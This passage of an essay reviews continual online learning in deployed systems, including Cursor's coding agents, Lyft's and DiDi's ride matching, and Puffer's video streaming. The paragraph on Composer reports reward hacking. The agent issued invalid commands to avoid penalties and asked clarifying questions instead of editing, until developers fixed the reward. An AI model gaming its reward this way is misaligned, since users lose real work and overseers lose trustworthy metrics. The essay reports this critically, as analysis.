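The cycle takes 1.5 to 2 hours because the training method is on-policy and needs data from the current version of the model. It is not evidence that programmers' habits change that quickly. Behdin and colleagues make the same point, attributing the constraint to the solution rather than the problem.

Tab also provides little evidence about dynamics shifts in the strict sense. Under the simplified reward, each suggestion is rewarded immediately and the model does not plan for the states that follow, so a change in users' preferences appears as a change in reward rather than in dynamics. The real reward is more complicated and accounts for the possibility of further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

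Even plentiful feedback can measure the wrong thing. GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that focusing heavily on acceptance rates can favor many short, simple suggestions. GitHub therefore began to optimize for the number of characters that users accept and keep, among other measures. Cursor's full reward accounts for the size of a suggestion, which partly addresses the problem.

#### The later results from Composer

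In March 2026, the company reported results from an A/B test of its coding agent, Composer, in which different users received different versions at the same time. The updated agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies, and the agent responded 10.3% faster. This is a better test than a before-and-after comparison because outside changes affect both groups. But Jackson and colleagues do not specify which version the control group used or how long the test ran, so the gains could again have come from one good round of training.

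Composer also shows that designing a trustworthy reward can take a lot of work. Besides issuing invalid commands to avoid penalties, the agent learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it had not written. The share of replies with edits fell sharply until the developers noticed and changed the reward. They argue that such tricks are easier to catch with real users than in a simulator, because users complain when they don't get what they need, although the developers still had to monitor the right metric.

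Cursor has since become Grok Build, as Bonifacic (2026) reported on November 30 in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*. Grok Build keeps Cursor's agent harness, the software around the model, but the published gains date from before the change.

### Lyft

Lyft's problem comes closer to the kind of sequential decision that reinforcement learning was designed for, because each trip moves a driver to a place where other riders may or may not be waiting. Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues (2023), in *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders*, describe how the company's algorithm learns the value V(s) of a driver in state s, meaning what the driver can expect to earn over the next few hours from that place and time. It then scores a possible trip by

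r + (1 − p)(γ^d V(s′) − V(s)),

where r is the expected fare, p the chance of a cancellation, d the length of the trip and s′ the driver's state at the destination.

Suppose a driver's current location is worth $200. One trip pays $30 and ends in a quiet suburb worth $170, while another pays $20 and ends at an airport worth $210. Ignoring cancellations and discounting, the first trip scores 30 + 170 − 200 = 0 and the second 20 + 210 − 200 = 30. Every few seconds, a conventional optimizer matches waiting riders with available drivers to get the highest total score. The system then uses the results to update the location values, V, by the temporal-difference rule.

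#### What Lyft compared

Lyft tested the algorithm in 2021 by switching it on and off in all its regions for a month. When it was on, 13% fewer ride requests failed for lack of a driver, riders canceled 3% less often, and the share of five-star ratings rose by 1%. Lyft used internal models to estimate that these improvements would bring in more than $30 million of additional revenue a year.

The control was Lyft's existing algorithm, which Azagirre and colleagues call myopic because it did not use long-term driver values. The new algorithm took future earnings into account and kept updating its estimates of them. The experiment measured the combined effect of these two changes, so a frozen table of driver values might have produced much of the gain that Behdin and colleagues attribute to online adaptation.

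In one San Francisco neighborhood, those values rose and fell with the time of day and the day of the week. A fixed table with an entry for each hour of the week could represent both cycles, but it would miss unusual events. In Miami, driver values rose above the previous week's on New Year's Eve, when drivers were scarce, and returned to similar levels in the last two days of that week. The estimates clearly responded to the shortage, but Azagirre and colleagues do not report how many extra rides resulted.

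Online learning was probably more useful in 2021 than it would be in a year with steadier demand. Lyft began the project during the COVID-19 pandemic, when demand collapsed and then recovered at different speeds in different places, so records from 2019 would have been a poor guide to current demand.

Lyft's algorithm estimates V as a weighted sum of factors such as map square, time and vehicle type, not with a deep network. Azagirre and colleagues considered deep networks not transparent enough for real-time use in such a critical part of the business. The algorithm's success therefore does not show that a deep network could keep learning for years without losing plasticity.

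The company has published less about matching since then. A March 2026 statement on Business Wire credits Nvidia's technology with faster data processing, lower computing costs and better matching. The statement describes a change of computing tools, so it does not help separate the two effects in the 2021 experiment.

### Other ride-hailing companies

The Chinese company DiDi came closer to the missing comparison, although only in simulation. *Reinforcement Learning in the Wild* (2022) used real data from three cities to compare a method that updates driver values during use with CVNet-B, a deep network that DiDi's researchers trained on past data and then froze. The updated method beat all its rivals on all three measures in two of the cities. But CVNet-B's values depend on both place and time, while the updated method's depend only on place, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning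 For Economics* (2026). The updates have to compensate for the missing time information, so part of what the method learns each day is a cycle that the frozen network already contains.

In A/B tests on DiDi's service, the new matching algorithm raised drivers' total income by over 1.3%. *Reinforcement Learning in the Wild* estimated improvements of up to 5.3% in major measures after full deployment in one international market. The larger figure is less certain because it depends on a statistical estimate of what would have happened without the change. The survey puts the reliably measured gains at around 1%. They are small partly because DiDi's earlier matching system was already good.

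Uber's *Reinforcement Learning for Modeling Marketplace Balance* describes a similar value function that the company improves through periodic retraining, a middle course between freezing it and updating it continually. Lyft updates after every round of matches. The companies' published results do not show which schedule earns more.

### A frozen and a retrained system on the same site

Puffer, a research project that streams live television, made the comparison that the ride-hailing companies did not. It randomly assigns viewers to different algorithms for choosing video quality. One of them, Fugu, uses a neural network to predict how long each piece of video will take to arrive, and a conventional controller then selects the quality. The evidence is indirect, because the network learns from recorded transmission times and not by reinforcement learning, but it covers almost three years of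 real use.

The researchers retrained Fugu every day on a million samples from the previous two weeks, weighting recent days more heavily. They also kept a copy from February 2019 that they never retrained. *On Sample Selection for Continual Learning* (2024) reports that daily retraining improved image quality by 0.17% and reduced the time spent stalled by 4.17%. In an earlier trial, Fugu's videos had stalled for 0.12% of the time, or about 4.3 seconds per hour. A 4.17% reduction from that level would cut stalling by about 0.2 seconds per hour.

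*Learning in situ* (2019) reports that Fugu outperformed the other algorithms over seven months in that earlier trial, and attributes this partly to training on data from the service itself. The two results suggest that a single round of training on such data provided most of the benefit, and about a thousand further rounds added little. Conditions on Puffer may have changed less than a ride-hailing market did during the pandemic.

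### Where fixed policies were enough

The policies that controlled stratospheric balloons and tokamaks stayed fixed during use. Behdin and colleagues attribute such successes to environments that were stationary or easy to simulate accurately, or to deployments so short or localized that conditions did not drift far from the training data.

A tokamak experiment of this kind lasts seconds, so the machine has little time to wear, and engineers can adjust the controller before the next one. The wind around a balloon changes constantly, but if the policy receives wind measurements, this is a change of state and not of dynamics. A slow gas leak that the policy could not observe would be a change of dynamics. The racing program GT Sophy, another of the paper's examples, had an even easier case because it competed in the same game it trained on.

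These projects show that a frozen policy can be good enough, though a learning policy might have done better. The conditions they operated under are much less common in services for people. According to Jackson and colleagues, the computer that runs Composer's commands is far easier to simulate than the person who gives Composer instructions. These services also run for years and constantly collect feedback, which is why the best cases for continual learning come from software companies.

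### What it costs to keep a system learning

An online learner needs a fast, reliable way to update its weights from each result. Behdin and colleagues recommend logging every interaction in a form the learner can use immediately. According to the survey, DiDi runs the learning separately from the part of the system that must answer riders quickly. DiDi did not deploy another adaptive component at large scale because its infrastructure could not easily supply real-time feedback on the whole service's performance.

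#### Testing by switching back and forth

Lyft could not test its algorithm by assigning half its users to each version, because both halves shared the same drivers. If the new algorithm moved drivers to better places, the control group would benefit too. It instead used a switchback test, which alternates between policies over time for everyone in a region. In a simplified design, a random draw decides which policy runs in a given hour, and the other policy runs in the next hour. The assignments are reversed the following week so that a busy Friday evening doesn't favor either policy.

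The new algorithm took two to three hours to show its full effect, because it can move drivers only by giving them trips. Lyft therefore needed blocks of more than four hours and discarded the data around each switch. Four-hour blocks provide only 42 observations per region each week, compared with 168 for one-hour blocks.

Adding a frozen copy as a third policy would make the test longer still. The number of observations needed is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size, so detecting an effect a quarter as large takes about 16 times as many. If online updates account for only a small part of the total gain, a month may be too short to measure that part. The test would also have to run long enough for the frozen copy to become outdated, which could take much longer than a month.

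#### Approving a system that keeps changing

A new version of Composer every five hours could mean about 1,750 rounds of pre-release tests a year, too many for people to review each version in depth. Suppose one version in a thousand is harmful and passes the tests. A company that releases monthly would release a harmful version about every 83 years, and one that releases every five hours would release almost two a year. But frequent releases usually change less at a time and can be replaced sooner, which limits the harm from each mistake.

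Lyft's learned values change between reviews, so the company cannot approve every version in advance. Behdin and colleagues recommend continuously monitoring performance, changes in the data and safety limits, with a fallback policy ready in case learning goes wrong. They also advise operators to treat saved models as evolving instead of as separate versions. Operators still need to save fixed versions so that they can return to an earlier policy. They also need to test the fallback regularly, since a policy that was safe two years ago may not suit current conditions.

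Continual online learning can also make work harder for other teams. In Kellogg Insight's *At Their Best, Self-Learning Algorithms Can Be a “Win-Win-Win”* (2023), Sébastien Martin, who worked on the Lyft project, gives the example of a pricing team running its own experiment. The team needs everything except the price to stay constant, but the matching algorithm may change its behavior during the experiment. Martin also worries that engineers will find it harder to improve an algorithm if they lose track of what it is doing. The project took more than a year, and Martin found it hard to persuade the rest of the company even to attempt it.
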